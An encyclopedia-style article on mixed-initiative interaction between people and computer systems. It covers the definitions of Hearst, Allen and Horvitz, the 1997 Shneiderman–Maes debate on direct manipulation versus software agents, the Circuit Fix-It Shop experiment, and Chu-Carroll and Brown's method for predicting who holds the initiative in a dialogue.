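# Mixed-initiative interaction between people and AI systems: who takes the lead, and when

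## What initiative means in work shared by a person and a computer

In mixed-initiative interaction, a person and a computer system share a task and either may take the lead. Taking the lead, or initiative, means deciding what the two do or discuss next instead of responding to what the other has just done. Under fixed initiative, one party always leads, such as the user of a search engine that waits for a query, or the system behind a telephone menu. The term dates back to at least 1970, when Carbonell used it for a teaching program that held a dialogue with students, according to Jiang and Arkin's *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*. It became established in the late 1990s among researchers on dialogue, planning and user interfaces. The question of who should lead and when has since come up again with robots, office software, chat assistants and agents that write code.

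In this invented example, the lead passes between a person and a travel assistant. Ana wants to travel from Lyon to Turin and asks which trains leave on Friday morning. The assistant lists two. So far Ana leads and the assistant responds. The assistant then takes the lead by adding that railway staff have called a strike for Friday, which Ana had not asked about. She asks what it would suggest, letting it lead the next step as well, and it proposes a coach at eight. Instead of accepting the coach, Ana takes back the lead by saying she would rather leave on Thursday after work and asking what is running then.

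When a person and a computer take turns throughout a task, the turn-taking does not show who is leading. Traum, in *Views on Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, compared initiative with tempo in chess. Chess players always alternate, but a player has the initiative only when they can use their turn for a plan of their own instead of having to answer a threat.

### The definitions of Hearst and Allen

In September 1999 the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* published three short essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues under the title *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*. Marti Hearst, who introduced them, thought there was a more productive way to frame the public debate over whether software agents should do users' work for them or leave users in control. AI researchers model human thinking so that a computer can act intelligently, while interface designers build on the user's intelligence, and she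 suggested that mixed-initiative interaction might link the two approaches. She defined it as a flexible strategy in which each party, human or computer, contributes what it is best suited to contribute at the most appropriate time. She became interested in the subject through AIDE, a system that helps people explore a dataset in a statistics package by suggesting steps and taking the user's guidance about what to do next.

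James Allen of the University of Rochester, who worked on planning systems, likewise wanted each party to do what it does best. He added that in the most general case the roles are not fixed in advance but "opportunistically negotiated between them as the problem is being solved", in the wording that Jiang and Arkin quote. Allen's general case excludes a permanent division of labour set by a designer, such as the computer calculating and the person judging, which a loose reading of Hearst's definition would allow. In the trip to Turin, the assistant knew about the strike and Ana knew when she finished work, and no designer could have known beforehand which fact would decide the plan.

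Horvitz's definition was close to both. He described methods that let users and automated services interleave their contributions efficiently and naturally to converge on a solution. *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction* (Horvitz, 1999), his essay in the 1999 collection, discusses the role of uncertainty in this. The three definitions broadly agree as descriptions of good teamwork, but they are less useful as tests. An observer cannot tell from a transcript whether a remark came at the most appropriate time, and Hearst's wording leaves open who should judge.

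### Allen's four levels

Allen also distinguished four levels of mixed-initiative interaction, which the survey *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) lists. At the first level, *unsolicited reporting*, a party passes on critical information as it arises, without being asked. The strike warning is an example. People also volunteer information to computers. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation* (Ramakrishnan, Capra and Pérez-Quiñones, 2002) describes a telephone service that takes pizza orders by asking for the size, topping and crust, in that order. When asked for the size, a caller says he would like a sausage pizza. The service acknowledges the sausage, asks for the size again, and later skips its question about toppings.

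They write this as (Is (Ic Rs) Rc), where I stands for initiative, R for response, s for the system and c for the caller. The caller's brief lead sits inside the system's longer one, and when it ends, the caller still has to answer the system's question. Even this small freedom gives the software many more cases to handle. Ignoring the order of facts within an utterance, a caller can give three facts in 13 ways (one way in one utterance, six in two utterances and six in three), and only one of these follows the system's script. They dealt with this by treating the script as a program with three empty slots. When the caller gives a fact, the program fills the matching slot, skips the question for it and continues with the remaining questions.

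The second level is *subdialogue initiation*, in which one party opens a side discussion to clarify or correct something and leads until the matter is resolved. For example, Ana's assistant might ask whether "Turin" means the city or the airport. *Conversational Information Seeking* cites a study from the 1999 collection in which people planned together and clarification made up 27% of the interactions, more than any other kind of mixed initiative. Because the study covered conversations between people, the figure isn't a guide to how often a computer should ask.

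At the third level, a party leads a fixed subtask. Once Ana has chosen a train, the assistant could lead the booking by asking for her name, seat choice and payment method, then return the lead to her. Traum describes a similar division by stages in TRAINS-93, a system for planning train movements with a user. The user led by default in stating the goal, since only the user knew it. The system led in checking the finished plan because it had information about travel times and obstacles. The task did not determine who should lead in making the plan, and the designers gave that role to the user.

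The fourth level is *negotiated mixed initiative*, in which the parties agree on who will lead. Allen mainly has in mind groups of software agents, each working out whether it is qualified for a task or should leave it to another. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the everyday example of a married couple who both come home with news, and one asks who should go first. Ana and the travel assistant might likewise pause planning the trip to divide up the work. She tells it to compare the coach fares while she looks for a hotel, it replies that it has no access to one company's fares, and she takes on checking those herself.

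### Task initiative and dialogue initiative

*Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions*, by Chu-Carroll and Brown, argued that there are two kinds of lead rather than one, and that different parties can hold them at the same time. Task initiative is the lead in developing the plan by proposing what should be done. Dialogue initiative is the lead in deciding what the conversation is about at the moment.

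In their example, a student tells an adviser that she wants to take NLP (natural language processing) to satisfy a seminar requirement, and asks who is teaching it. If the adviser just answers that Dr. Smith is, the student keeps both leads. The adviser could instead say "You can't take NLP", because the student has not taken the prerequisite AI course. This changes the subject from the teacher to whether the plan works, so the adviser has taken the dialogue initiative, but the student still has to find another way to meet the requirement. In the fullest reply, the adviser raises the same objection, then recommends taking distributed programming for the requirement and sitting in on NLP. The adviser is now making the plan as well, and holds both leads.

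Taking the task initiative also means taking the dialogue initiative, because proposing an action turns the conversation to that action. But a party can take the dialogue initiative alone, by objecting, correcting or asking a question without proposing anything. In the recorded planning conversations that Chu-Carroll and Brown labelled, different parties held the two initiatives in about a quarter of the turns, which is often enough to matter to a designer. For example, a system that tells a traveller "There is a strike on Friday" takes only the dialogue initiative, while one that says "take the coach at eight" takes the task initiative too. The traveller may be glad of the warning and still want to choose the route herself. A system with a single setting for how much initiative it takes cannot give her warnings without also proposing routes.

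Questions are harder to sort than objections. Kruijff-Korbayova's *Initiative* (2003) gives the usual view that whoever asks a question has the dialogue initiative, since the other party then has to respond to it in some way. That holds for a request for a fact, such as the distance between two towns. But among the cues Chu-Carroll and Brown collected, a question asking the other party to assess a plan often passes the dialogue initiative to that party, and "Any suggestions?" gives away both leads, as Ana's request for a suggestion did. Counting who asks the most questions would therefore be a poor way to tell who is in charge.

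Designers of spoken systems had a practical reason to keep the dialogue initiative with the machine. Kruijff-Korbayova explains that a narrow question allows few answers, and speech recognition works better when it has fewer possibilities to tell apart. The drawbacks are longer prompts and a rigid conversation. In an example from the teaching slides *Initiative*, a bank's telephone menu lets callers open an account, check a balance or hear about special offers. A caller who asks to close an account hears the menu again from the beginning.

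### Grounding

In real conversation, nobody purely leads. Even a speaker with a firm agenda is partly responding, because a remark that ignored the previous one would not belong to the conversation. Traum's test for free conversation is therefore whether a speaker only responds or also goes on to pursue their own objectives.

Part of responding is grounding, which means establishing that both sides understand the same thing. When the pizza service says "Okay, sausage", it confirms that it has registered the topping and gives the caller a chance to object if it is wrong. Grounding extends beyond words to goals, what each party is attending to, and what each believes the other can do. Two people carrying a sofa through a doorway do much of it with glances and small tugs. A breakdown of mutual understanding contributed to the runway collision at Tenerife in 1977, in which 583 people died.

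Grounding matters for initiative because a party that takes the lead acts on its own understanding of the task. The assistant might take "Thursday after work" to mean five o'clock when Ana finishes at seven. She would see the mistake immediately if the assistant only listed trains, but if it went ahead and booked one, the mistake would show up on her ticket.

### What depends on the choice of definition

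Jiang and Arkin surveyed the field for their work on robots and found no consensus on what initiative means. They objected that Allen's and Horvitz's definitions describe how initiative is mixed but not what initiative is. They set out three senses from earlier work by Cohen and colleagues: controlling the flow of a conversation, exercising the power to perform a task, and seizing control of a conversation by presenting a goal.

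The same behaviour can count as initiative in one of these senses and not in another. If the travel assistant only mentions the strike, it has taken control of the conversation but has performed no task and presented no goal. If it instead reserves a seat on the coach without saying anything, it has taken no initiative in the conversational senses, but it has taken a large step on its own in the sense concerned with performing tasks. Anyone who measures initiative by what a system says will miss the second case, which is the more serious omission for software that can act as well as talk.

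Definitions also differ over which arrangements count as mixed-initiative. Jiang and Arkin call an initiative mixed only when each member of the team has the authority to seize it from the other. They divide a mission into setting the goal, planning and execution. If the human sets the goal and makes the plan, and the robot alone carries it out, each leads part of the mission, but neither may take over the other's part, so by their standard the initiative is not mixed. Allen's scheme is broader, since leading a fixed subtask is one of his four levels. Traum pointed out that "mixed" can describe either an actual conversation in which the lead passed between the participants or the rules of a conversation that would allow this. A system that is free to interrupt but never does is mixed-initiative only in the second sense.

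Jiang and Arkin found that many robot systems called mixed-initiative were heavily one-sided, because the human could take control from the robot but not the reverse. They thought this missed part of the purpose of mixed initiative, since a robot may need to step in when its operator is drowsy or dangerously inattentive. The one-sidedness can also be deliberate. TRAINS-93 gave up the lead whenever the user tried to take it, because its programmers had ranked its obligations to the user above its own goals.

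Researchers disagree in the same way about the related term "adjustable autonomy", which means that the range of decisions a system may take alone can change while it works. Some use the term for systems that adjust their own freedom, for instance by handing a hard decision back to a person. Others reserve it for systems whose freedom only a human supervisor can widen or narrow. The two kinds of system may look alike in routine use.

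## The 1997 Shneiderman–Maes debate: user control or software agents

The public debate that Hearst wanted to reframe was mainly between Ben Shneiderman, who headed the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory at the University of Maryland, and Pattie Maes, who directed the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Laboratory. They debated on stage twice in 1997, in January at IUI 97 (a conference on intelligent user interfaces) and in March at CHI 97 (a general conference on human-computer interaction). *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts, mostly from the January session. Shneiderman wanted users to stay in control and have better tools for doing so. Maes thought people would soon have too much to do on computers to control all of it themselves.

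### What the two speakers showed

Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which users act on visible objects. His paper for the January conference, *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, sets three conditions for such interfaces. The objects and actions of interest must stay on display. Users must point, drag or press labelled buttons instead of typing commands in a special syntax. Each operation must be quick, small and reversible, with an effect that is visible immediately.

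Shneiderman's main example was FilmFinder, which plots about 1,500 films as coloured dots on axes of year and popularity. Someone who wants a short, recent drama drags a slider for length, presses a button for the category and zooms in on the later years. The display updates within a tenth of a second. Once fewer than 25 films remain, their titles appear, and the user can click on one to see its details. The software never proposes a film, so the user always takes the initiative.

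He also showed a similar plot for 4,700 young offenders, of age against the number of days officials took to decide on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, but many cases took much longer. Some dots formed odd lines that looked at first like a bug in the program. Clicking on them revealed a series of drug arrests, all in one county on one day. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person might notice in such a display. A program told to look for matching dates and charges would have found these arrests, but nobody had thought to look for them.

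At the time, "interface agent" meant software that watched a user's activity and acted on the user's behalf. Maes preferred the term "software agent" and named four ways agents differed from ordinary programs: they are tailored to the user's habits and interests, they take the initiative, they keep running while the user does other things, and they adapt as the user's interests change. Letizia, which Henry Lieberman built in Maes's laboratory, recorded keywords from the web pages a person visited. It then searched the pages linked from the current one and pointed out any that matched, such as pages about scuba diving on an entertainment site.

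Kasbah went further than Letizia, which left it to the user to follow a link, because a Kasbah agent could conclude a sale. A student could tell the agent to sell a U2 album, asking $12 at first, accepting no less than $9, and keeping the price high until near the end of two months. The agent then negotiated with buyers or their agents.

### Predictability, accomplishment and responsibility

Shneiderman's first complaint was that users cannot predict what an agent will do. He wrote that when software changes its behaviour because of a guess, users have to stop to see what has happened, and they may worry about what will change next or how to restore the earlier state. Asking permission first helps, but the question also interrupts them. He expected users to lose trust quickly in a system even if its guesses were only occasionally wrong.

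He also thought people wanted to feel that they had done the job themselves. Responsibility mattered most to him. He objected to press reports that blamed the computer for failures, because he believed that either the programmers or the operators cause them. He thought agent designers rarely gave users a way to monitor what an agent was doing, which made it hard for users to take responsibility for the result.

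Shneiderman still supported automation, but he wanted users to specify what the computer should repeat, as drivers do when they tune a car radio and hold down a button to store the station. He wanted graphical software to let users record a series of steps and replay it, and he called the lack of such tools after 15 years of graphical interfaces embarrassing. With a recorded procedure, the computer does more of the work, but the user still decides what it does and when.

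### Complexity, untrained users and limited attention

Maes argued that direct manipulation suited a kind of computing that was disappearing. Twenty years earlier, one person typically used one computer, and every file was where that person had put it. The Web, by contrast, changed constantly and had no overall order. The typical user was now a consumer who could not program a video recorder, rather than a professional. People also had more and more things to keep track of, and she saw delegation as the only remedy for this overload, much as professors already delegate work to their students. In her written statement in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), she predicted that agents would give almost anyone the kind of support staff that only a privileged few then had.

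Maes did not think a better interface would remove the need for agents. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she said, she would still leave the repair to a mechanic. She would learn nothing about cars that way, but she preferred to learn about other things. She would also give up control over the details, which she didn't mind as long as the mechanic did the job reasonably well. The comparison works best where the customer can judge the result. A driver can usually tell whether the car runs, but a seller whose Kasbah agent gets $9 for an album may never know whether a buyer would have paid $11.

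### Replies and concessions

Shneiderman welcomed what he called a new Pattie Maes. He read out an earlier passage in which she had described agents as living entities on the screen with animated faces, and contrasted it with her closing slide about user understanding and control. Maes answered that the passage came from separate work on synthetic characters, and agreed that the most successful agents so far were almost invisible. In her written statement for CHI 97, she had said that direct manipulation "will have to give way to some form of delegation". On stage in January she called the two approaches complementary, saying that an agent can never foresee everything a user wants and that the user still needs a good way to do things directly.

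Shneiderman and Maes each cited Firefly, a website from Maes's company that recommended films and music, in support of their own side. Shneiderman said he could find no agents there, only a pleasant direct manipulation interface. Maes said an agent was tracking users' preferences and telling them about films or other people that might interest them. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", saying that adaptive methods might be useful below the surface if the visible interface stayed predictable, just as a car engine adjusts to the temperature while the driver turns the key. But an engine controller only carries out what the driver has asked for, while Firefly could take the initiative by suggesting a stranger the user had never asked to meet, even if its machinery was hidden.

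As a compromise, Maes proposed a version of FilmFinder in which an agent would learn the user's tastes and highlight promising areas of the display. The user would keep all the sliders and could ignore the highlighting. This is a small, clear example of mixed initiative. In his closing remarks, Shneiderman said that agents might mature in a similar way, handling processes out of sight behind a direct manipulation interface.

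When an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes said she worked on problems where a mistake does little harm, such as suggesting a poor web page, because agents that are always right would be very hard to build. Shneiderman said that in an emergency people tend to switch off automation whose behaviour they cannot predict, even when it might have helped. Maes thought much of their disagreement came from working on different problems, since he mostly studied professionals with well-organised data and she studied casual users of the Web.

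At CHI 97, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. Alan Wexelblat was using it to photograph the event at the time, and almost all of his pictures were unusable because the camera focused on the centre of the frame, where the poster behind the speakers was. Shneiderman partly blamed himself for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat for using it, and the manufacturer for not showing the user what was in focus.

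### Facts, values and the evidence for either side

Part of the dispute was about facts, which experiments or experience could settle. Shneiderman claimed that direct manipulation makes people faster and less prone to error. Maes claimed that the Web was too unstructured for anyone to visualise, and that overload would force people to delegate. Shneiderman's statement that most users want to be in control was also a factual claim, though it sounds like a value judgement, and he could have tested it by studying people's preferences. Evidence could not settle other questions, such as how much a sense of accomplishment is worth, whether people lose something by never learning about engines, and who should answer for an agent's mistakes.

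The evidence on both sides was thin. Shneiderman reported that people found information faster with FilmFinder and a similar tool for house-hunting than by typing queries in ordinary language. But in both conditions the user asked and the computer responded, so the comparison did not test whether agents should take the lead. He also pointed to commercial failures such as Bob, a Microsoft program with cartoon helpers. These failures were evidence against humanlike characters, which Maes was not defending.

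The study closest to the dispute was Allen Cypher's seven-person test of a program called Eager. Eager monitored what users did in HyperCard, a program for making linked screens of information. When it detected a repeated sequence, it displayed a small smiling cat and offered to carry out the remaining repetitions. Shneiderman called Cypher's success on two specific tasks encouraging but said the approach had proved hard to generalise.

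Maes mentioned tests of Kasbah with 200 people but gave no results. The conference's press release, *Software Agents Hotly Debated at Conference on Computers and Human Factors* (1997), said that successful agents were very rare. Both debaters cited the video recorder as evidence. Maes argued that the clocks blinking 12:00 in homes around the world showed that untrained people needed help, while Shneiderman argued that people's reluctance to program a recording showed that they avoid machines they find complex and unpredictable. Neither presented an experiment comparing a good visual interface with an agent on the same task, although Shneiderman ended by calling for studies of real users doing real tasks.

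### Horvitz and Hearst recast the question

More automation does not always mean less user control, although the opposition in the debate's title assumes that it does. Maes's highlighted version of FilmFinder adds automation and keeps all of the user's controls. Kasbah takes away some control, since the seller no longer decides the asking price from day to day, but the seller still sets the price limits and the deadline.

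In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz looked for ways to combine the two approaches. He warned against using elaborate reasoning software to make up for a bad interface, and equally against refusing automation that would save users real effort. He found that agents guessed users' goals poorly, acted at bad times, gave too little weight to the consequences of being wrong, and gave users few chances to guide them or correct the results.

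Several of Horvitz's twelve principles respond to complaints like Shneiderman's. Users should be able to start and stop an automated service directly and refine what it produces. When a system is unsure what the user wants, it should do less, but do it correctly. Horvitz's scheduling assistant, LookOut, chose whether to act, ask or stay silent by comparing the likely benefits and drawbacks. Hearst similarly proposed linking the research fields of AI and interface design. Designers now had to work out when each party should lead, and on what evidence. None of the principles covers who is responsible for a wrong action, a question Shneiderman had made central to the debate.

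### Shneiderman's two axes

Shneiderman later criticized the premise that more automation means less human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020), he attributed this view to the habit of drawing the two as opposite ends of one line, as a well-known ten-level scale of automation does and as he had done in his own writing. He put them on separate axes and argued that a good design can provide high levels of both.

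In this framework, Shneiderman rates the phone camera high in both human control and automation. It adjusts its aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands, while the user frames the picture, chooses the moment and can touch the point that should be sharp. Touching to focus would have saved Wexelblat's photographs. Playing the piano is high in human control and low in automation, because people want to master it themselves. An airbag is high in automation and low in human control, because it has to inflate faster than anyone could decide.

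He also sketched four ways to give pain medication to hospital patients, one for each combination:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and a lock prevents doses too close together. | The patient squeezes a trigger for more, and software chooses a suitable dose and prevents overdoses. |
| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount. | A machine chooses the doses from the time of day, activity and body sensors. |

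The two axes, automation and human control, are not independent when only one party can make a decision, such as the size of the next dose. Letting the software choose the dose increases automation and necessarily reduces the patient's control. The lock likewise overrides the trigger for six to ten minutes after a dose, and it protects the patient only because the patient cannot overrule it.

User control and automation can vary independently when a system involves many decisions. A camera can set the exposure and leave the framing to the user, so there is plenty of both automation and user control. A high score on both axes then describes how the decisions are divided as a whole, and gives little information about who makes any one of them.

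One reply is that control also includes setting limits beforehand, overriding the machine and undoing what it did. Shneiderman's main example of excessive automation, the Boeing 737 MAX, partly supports this. Its manual did not mention an automatic flight-control system, and pilots had no training in switching it off. Telling them about the system and training them would have increased their control without removing any automation. But an override only settles in advance whose action takes precedence when the person and the machine conflict, and some actions, such as injecting a dose, cannot be undone.

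The objection does not refute Shneiderman's more modest claim that one system can offer a lot of both control and automation. He wrote that designers should aim for this often but not always, and he called for objective measures of control and autonomy, without which a system's place on the chart is a matter of judgement. *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026), which applies the framework to teaching, still makes the stronger claim, describing control and automation as independent dimensions. A teacher can let software draft comments on an essay and still decide the grade, but the teacher and the software cannot both make the final decision on that grade.

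### The debaters on language-model agents

UIST, a conference on user interface technology, announced that Maes and Shneiderman would return for its 2026 meeting in Detroit. According to the announcement, neither side won in 1997. Direct manipulation remained the basis of graphical and touch interfaces, while Maes's agents came into use under other names, such as recommender systems and AI copilots.

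Shneiderman still rejects the word "agent". In a letter to a mailing list, *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* (2026), he called AI "just a tool (or a supertool)" and held that only people have intentions. He proposed that ChatGPT users start with a request in ordinary language and refine it with a control panel of goals, styles, tones and formats. He wrote that ChatGPT had 25 built-in styles that most users did not know about. He would let AI set the panel's defaults and make recommendations, which is close to the highlighted FilmFinder that Maes had suggested. A panel works well when designers can list the choices in advance, but it is less clear how it would help when an agent meets unforeseen choices in the middle of a long task.

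The same letter includes a reply from Chirag Shah, who studies how people search for information. Shah accepted that AI is a tool but thought that calling it "just" a tool understated the stakes, because a hammer does not change what its users believe they know or weaken their motivation to learn.

Maes still favours agents but criticises how companies build them. She told Rogers, in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, that "extremely naive" engineers were optimising the technology and neglecting its users, who then trust answers they should not. In an interview for Masters of Scale's *What humans get (and don’t get) from AI*, she said her group had been "a little bit too early" with software agents in the 1990s.

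She has also become more worried about what people lose when they delegate. In 1997 she was content never to learn how her car worked. In the later interview she objected that students hand their homework to AI and learn nothing from it. Learning is the purpose of homework, whereas a car owner only needs the car to work. Her group has therefore been building tutors that respond to a student's question with more questions. Such a tutor takes the dialogue initiative and leaves the student to work out the answer.

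## The Circuit Fix-It Shop: measuring who leads a conversation

When Shneiderman and Maes debated in 1997, neither could cite an experiment in which the same system led in one condition and followed in the other. Smith and Gordon published one that year, though with a system that people spoke to. In *Effects of Variable Initiative on Linguistic Behavior* (1997), they analysed 141 conversations, containing 2,840 user utterances, between students and a program called the Circuit Fix-It Shop.

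The program helped people repair a circuit built from a Radio Shack hobby kit. A working circuit alternately flashed a 1 and a 7 on a small display, and a faulty one was usually missing one or two wires. The program treated each step of the repair as something to prove. When the proof lacked a fact, such as the position of a switch, the program asked the user for it. Its vocabulary was 125 words. Users had to begin each utterance with "verbie" and end it with "over", and then usually waited five to ten seconds for a reply.

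### Four modes and a rule for choosing the reply

Smith and Gordon say a party has the initiative when its goals for the task currently have priority. In practice, this depended on whether the system let the user leave the current topic to discuss another part of the repair. They defined four modes, from full computer control to full user control.

In their example, the user says "the light is off". The system has a stored fact that the light comes on when the switch is up, so its own next goal is to get the switch up. It assumes that the user is concerned with the light, simply because the last utterance mentioned it. Inferring the user's whole plan would have taken too long in a live conversation. The mode then determines the reply:

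| Mode | Who controls the conversation | Reply to "the light is off" |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | The computer, completely. It allows no change of topic. | It tells the user to put the switch up. |
| Suggestive | The computer, less strictly. It allows short detours to closely related topics. | It asks about the position of the switch when the light is off. |
| Declarative | The user, who can change topic at any time. The computer may volunteer relevant facts. | It mentions that the light is on when the switch is up. |
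| Passive | The user, completely. The computer gives information only in answer to a question. | It acknowledges the remark. |

In the suggestive and declarative modes, the system searches the stored facts for a link between its goal and the user's topic. Here the link is the fact about the switch and the light. If there is no link, the system returns to its goal in suggestive mode, while in declarative mode it offers another fact about the user's topic that the user has not yet heard.

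A declarative system can take the dialogue initiative by raising a fact, but the task initiative stays with the user. The travel assistant does much the same when it mentions a strike and lets Ana choose the route.

### What changed when the user had control

Smith and Gordon compared only the directive and declarative modes. Their eight subjects were Duke University undergraduates who had taken a computer science course but were not studying electrical engineering. In the first session, each practised on four problems in directive mode. In two later sessions, one in directive mode and the other in declarative mode, they attempted up to ten problems each. Half had the declarative session first.

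In one directive conversation, a user and the system took 35 utterances to find and replace a missing wire. The system asked for every switch setting and every reading of the display. In a declarative conversation with the same wire missing, they took seven. The user set the switch and the knob without speaking, looked at the display, and told the system which wire was missing. The system confirmed that a wire belonged there, and the user added it and tested the circuit without help.

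The averages differed in the same direction:

| | Directive | Declarative |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a completed conversation | 8.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| User utterances per completed conversation | 27.6 | 10.7 |
| Side discussions opened by the user | 9% | 37% |
| Misunderstandings the user tried to correct, once told of them | 24% | 52% |
| User utterances the system misunderstood | 15.0% | 24.7% |
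| Attempted repairs completed | 88% | 80% |

The "side discussions" are stretches of conversation about one phase of the repair: assessing the fault, diagnosing it, repairing it or testing the result. The testing phase accounted for more than half of the reduction in utterances, falling from an average of 23 utterances to 5, counting both speakers. In that phase users could see for themselves whether the circuit worked, and in declarative mode they no longer had to report each reading.

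Testing also accounts for most of the rise in user-opened discussions. In declarative mode, users opened 109 discussions, 77 of them about testing, where they knew what to do. They opened only 7 of the 103 discussions about diagnosis, where they still needed help. Even with the user in control, the system started nearly two thirds of the discussions.

The correction figures show a drawback of directive mode. When the system misheard something important, the experimenter could tell users how the system had interpreted their words, but not what to do about it. The program treated a user's attempt to correct the mistake as a change of subject, which it ignored in directive mode. Smith and Gordon think this is why users mostly gave up trying to make corrections.

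Directive mode nevertheless completed more repairs, probably because of speech recognition errors. The recogniser got only half of all utterances right word for word. Users in declarative mode spoke in longer phrases, which were harder to recognise, and the system was more likely to base its reply on a misrecognised utterance. The experimenter had to step in once every 6 user utterances in declarative mode, compared with once every 18 in directive mode. Misrecognition caused 13 of the 23 failures overall. A better recogniser might have narrowed or closed the gap in completed repairs, and users would still have saved time by not discussing every switch.

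Smith and Gordon cite a similar trade-off in Danieli and Gerbino's study of a train enquiry system. The strategy resembling directive mode succeeded more often, and the one resembling declarative mode was faster and less frustrating for experienced users. The Circuit Fix-It Shop study had only eight students, too few to show much about how experience affects which mode works best. Those who had the declarative session last were about a minute and a half faster in it than those who had it earlier, but individual times varied so widely that Smith and Gordon advised caution.

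### What a fixed mode leaves untested

Smith and Gordon kept the mode fixed throughout each session because they first had to show that the level of initiative affected behaviour at all. They called this "variable initiative", a step towards mixed initiative. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a system would do better by changing mode partway through a repair, for instance by guiding a beginner through the diagnosis and then letting the beginner lead during the test. It also cannot show how the system would recognise when to change, or whether users would notice and follow the change. The experiment did not test the suggestive and passive modes.

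Smith and Gordon conjectured that changing the mode between conversations would not be enough. *Extending the State of the Art*, from Smith and Hipp's book on the same system, lists among their unsolved problems when to change the mode and how to keep the conversation coherent when it changes.

Smith and Gordon also used the transcripts to track who controlled the conversation from utterance to utterance, with rules based on whether someone was asserting, asking, commanding or just saying "okay". Control changed hands once every 15.8 utterances in directive mode and once every 3.3 in declarative mode. They suggested that more frequent changes might indicate a user who was gaining experience and could take over more of the task. But most changes happened because the user either introduced new information about the task or corrected a misunderstanding. Frequent corrections may mean that the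 conversation is going badly, and a system that responded by giving up more control could make it worse.

### Cues that the lead is about to change

Chu-Carroll and Brown objected that Smith and Hipp's modes could not change during a conversation. Their own method predicts, after every turn, who will hold the task initiative and who will hold the dialogue initiative in the next one. They developed it on the TRAINS91 dialogues, transcripts of conversations in which a "manager" with a goal planned rail shipments with a partner in the role of the system. They labelled 1,042 turns:

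| | Manager holds task initiative | System holds task initiative |
|---|---|---|
| **Manager holds dialogue initiative** | 727 turns (69.8%) | 4 turns (0.4%) |
| **System holds dialogue initiative** | 274 turns (26.3%) | 37 turns (3.5%) |

The system mostly questioned or corrected a plan the manager was making. The four turns in the top right cell fit poorly with Chu-Carroll and Brown's own account, in which a party that takes over the task initiative also takes the dialogue initiative.

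From the transcripts and earlier research they collected eight types of cue:

| Cue | Example | Expected effect on the next turn |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit request | "Let me handle this one" | The speaker leads in both senses. A request for suggestions passes both leads to the hearer. |
| Silence at the end of an utterance | A noticeable pause | The hearer takes both. |
| No new information | "Right", or repeating the plan | The hearer takes both. |
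| Question | "How far is it from Bath to Corning?" | The speaker keeps the dialogue initiative. If the question asks for an assessment of a plan, the hearer takes it. |
| Obligation fulfilled | Answering a request, or finishing an interruption | The lead goes back to the hearer. |
| Invalid proposal or belief | A plan to make juice without fetching oranges | The hearer steps in to correct it. |
| Suboptimal proposal | Asking about Friday when Thursday has seats | The hearer offers something better. |
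| Ambiguity | "Take one of the engines" | The hearer settles which one. |

A program can detect many of the cues from the wording or the previous turns, but detecting the last three requires knowledge of the task. A system has a reason to take the lead only after it evaluates the plan and discovers that the plan lacks oranges.

### Combining the evidence

Cues can conflict, and some are stronger than others. Chu-Carroll and Brown used Dempster's rule to combine them, part of a theory of evidence that Glenn Shafer published in 1976. Each piece of evidence has a total weight of 1, which can be split between the speaker, the hearer and "undecided". The undecided share distinguishes weak evidence from evidence that points equally to both parties. If a cue gives the hearer a weight of 0.5, the other 0.5 goes to undecided, not to the speaker.

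To take an invented case, suppose that the current evidence gives the speaker 0.6 and leaves 0.4 undecided, and that a cue then gives the hearer 0.5. Dempster's rule multiplies every share of one by every share of the other:

- The speaker gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, from current support that meets the undecided part of the cue.
- The hearer gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, from the cue's support that meets the undecided part of the current evidence.
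- Undecided gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20.
- The remaining 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 supports the speaker and the hearer at once. The rule discards this contradiction.

Dividing the surviving shares by their total of 0.70 makes them add up to 1 again. The speaker then has 0.43, the hearer 0.29 and undecided 0.29 (rounded), so the speaker keeps the lead. With a stronger cue of 0.8, the surviving shares are 0.12 for the speaker, 0.32 for the hearer and 0.08 for undecided. Dividing by their total of 0.52 gives the speaker 0.23 and the hearer 0.62, so the lead shifts to the hearer.

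Chu-Carroll and Brown's program divides all the current evidence about who leads between the speaker and the hearer. If one starts at 0.6 and the other at 0.4, the cue of 0.5 in favor of the second is enough to give the second the lead, by 0.57 to 0.43.

The program learned the strength of each cue from the labelled conversations. At first, all of each cue's weight was unassigned. The program predicted the next leader at each turn, and after a wrong prediction it moved some of the cue's unassigned weight to the party that had actually led. If a cue had a record of correct predictions, the program did not adjust its weight after an occasional wrong one, which kept exceptions from distorting the weights. Chu-Carroll and Brown split the conversations into eight sets by pairs of speakers and tested the program on each set after training it on the other seven.

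### How good the predictions were

The program predicted the holder of the task initiative correctly in 99.1% of turns and the holder of the dialogue initiative in 87.8%. The same participant usually keeps the lead from one turn to the next, so a method that ignored all cues and always predicted no change still scored 96.8% and 74.9%. Using the cues cut the number of errors for the dialogue initiative by about half, from 262 to 127, and corrected 24 of the 1,042 turns for the task initiative.

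The few changes in task initiative were also the hardest for the program to catch. It missed 6 of the 11 that occurred when a proposal was invalid, suboptimal or ambiguous. A designer would particularly want to get these cases right, because this is when the other party starts proposing what to do instead.

Chu-Carroll and Brown tested the weights learned from TRAINS91 on four other collections of conversations. The cues improved the prediction of dialogue initiative by 8 to 11 percentage points in all four. The gain was smallest in casual telephone conversations about credit cards, which have no shared task to constrain them. The collections differed greatly in who led. Travel agents held the task initiative in 58% of turns when booking flights, while people giving someone else directions on a map held it throughout.

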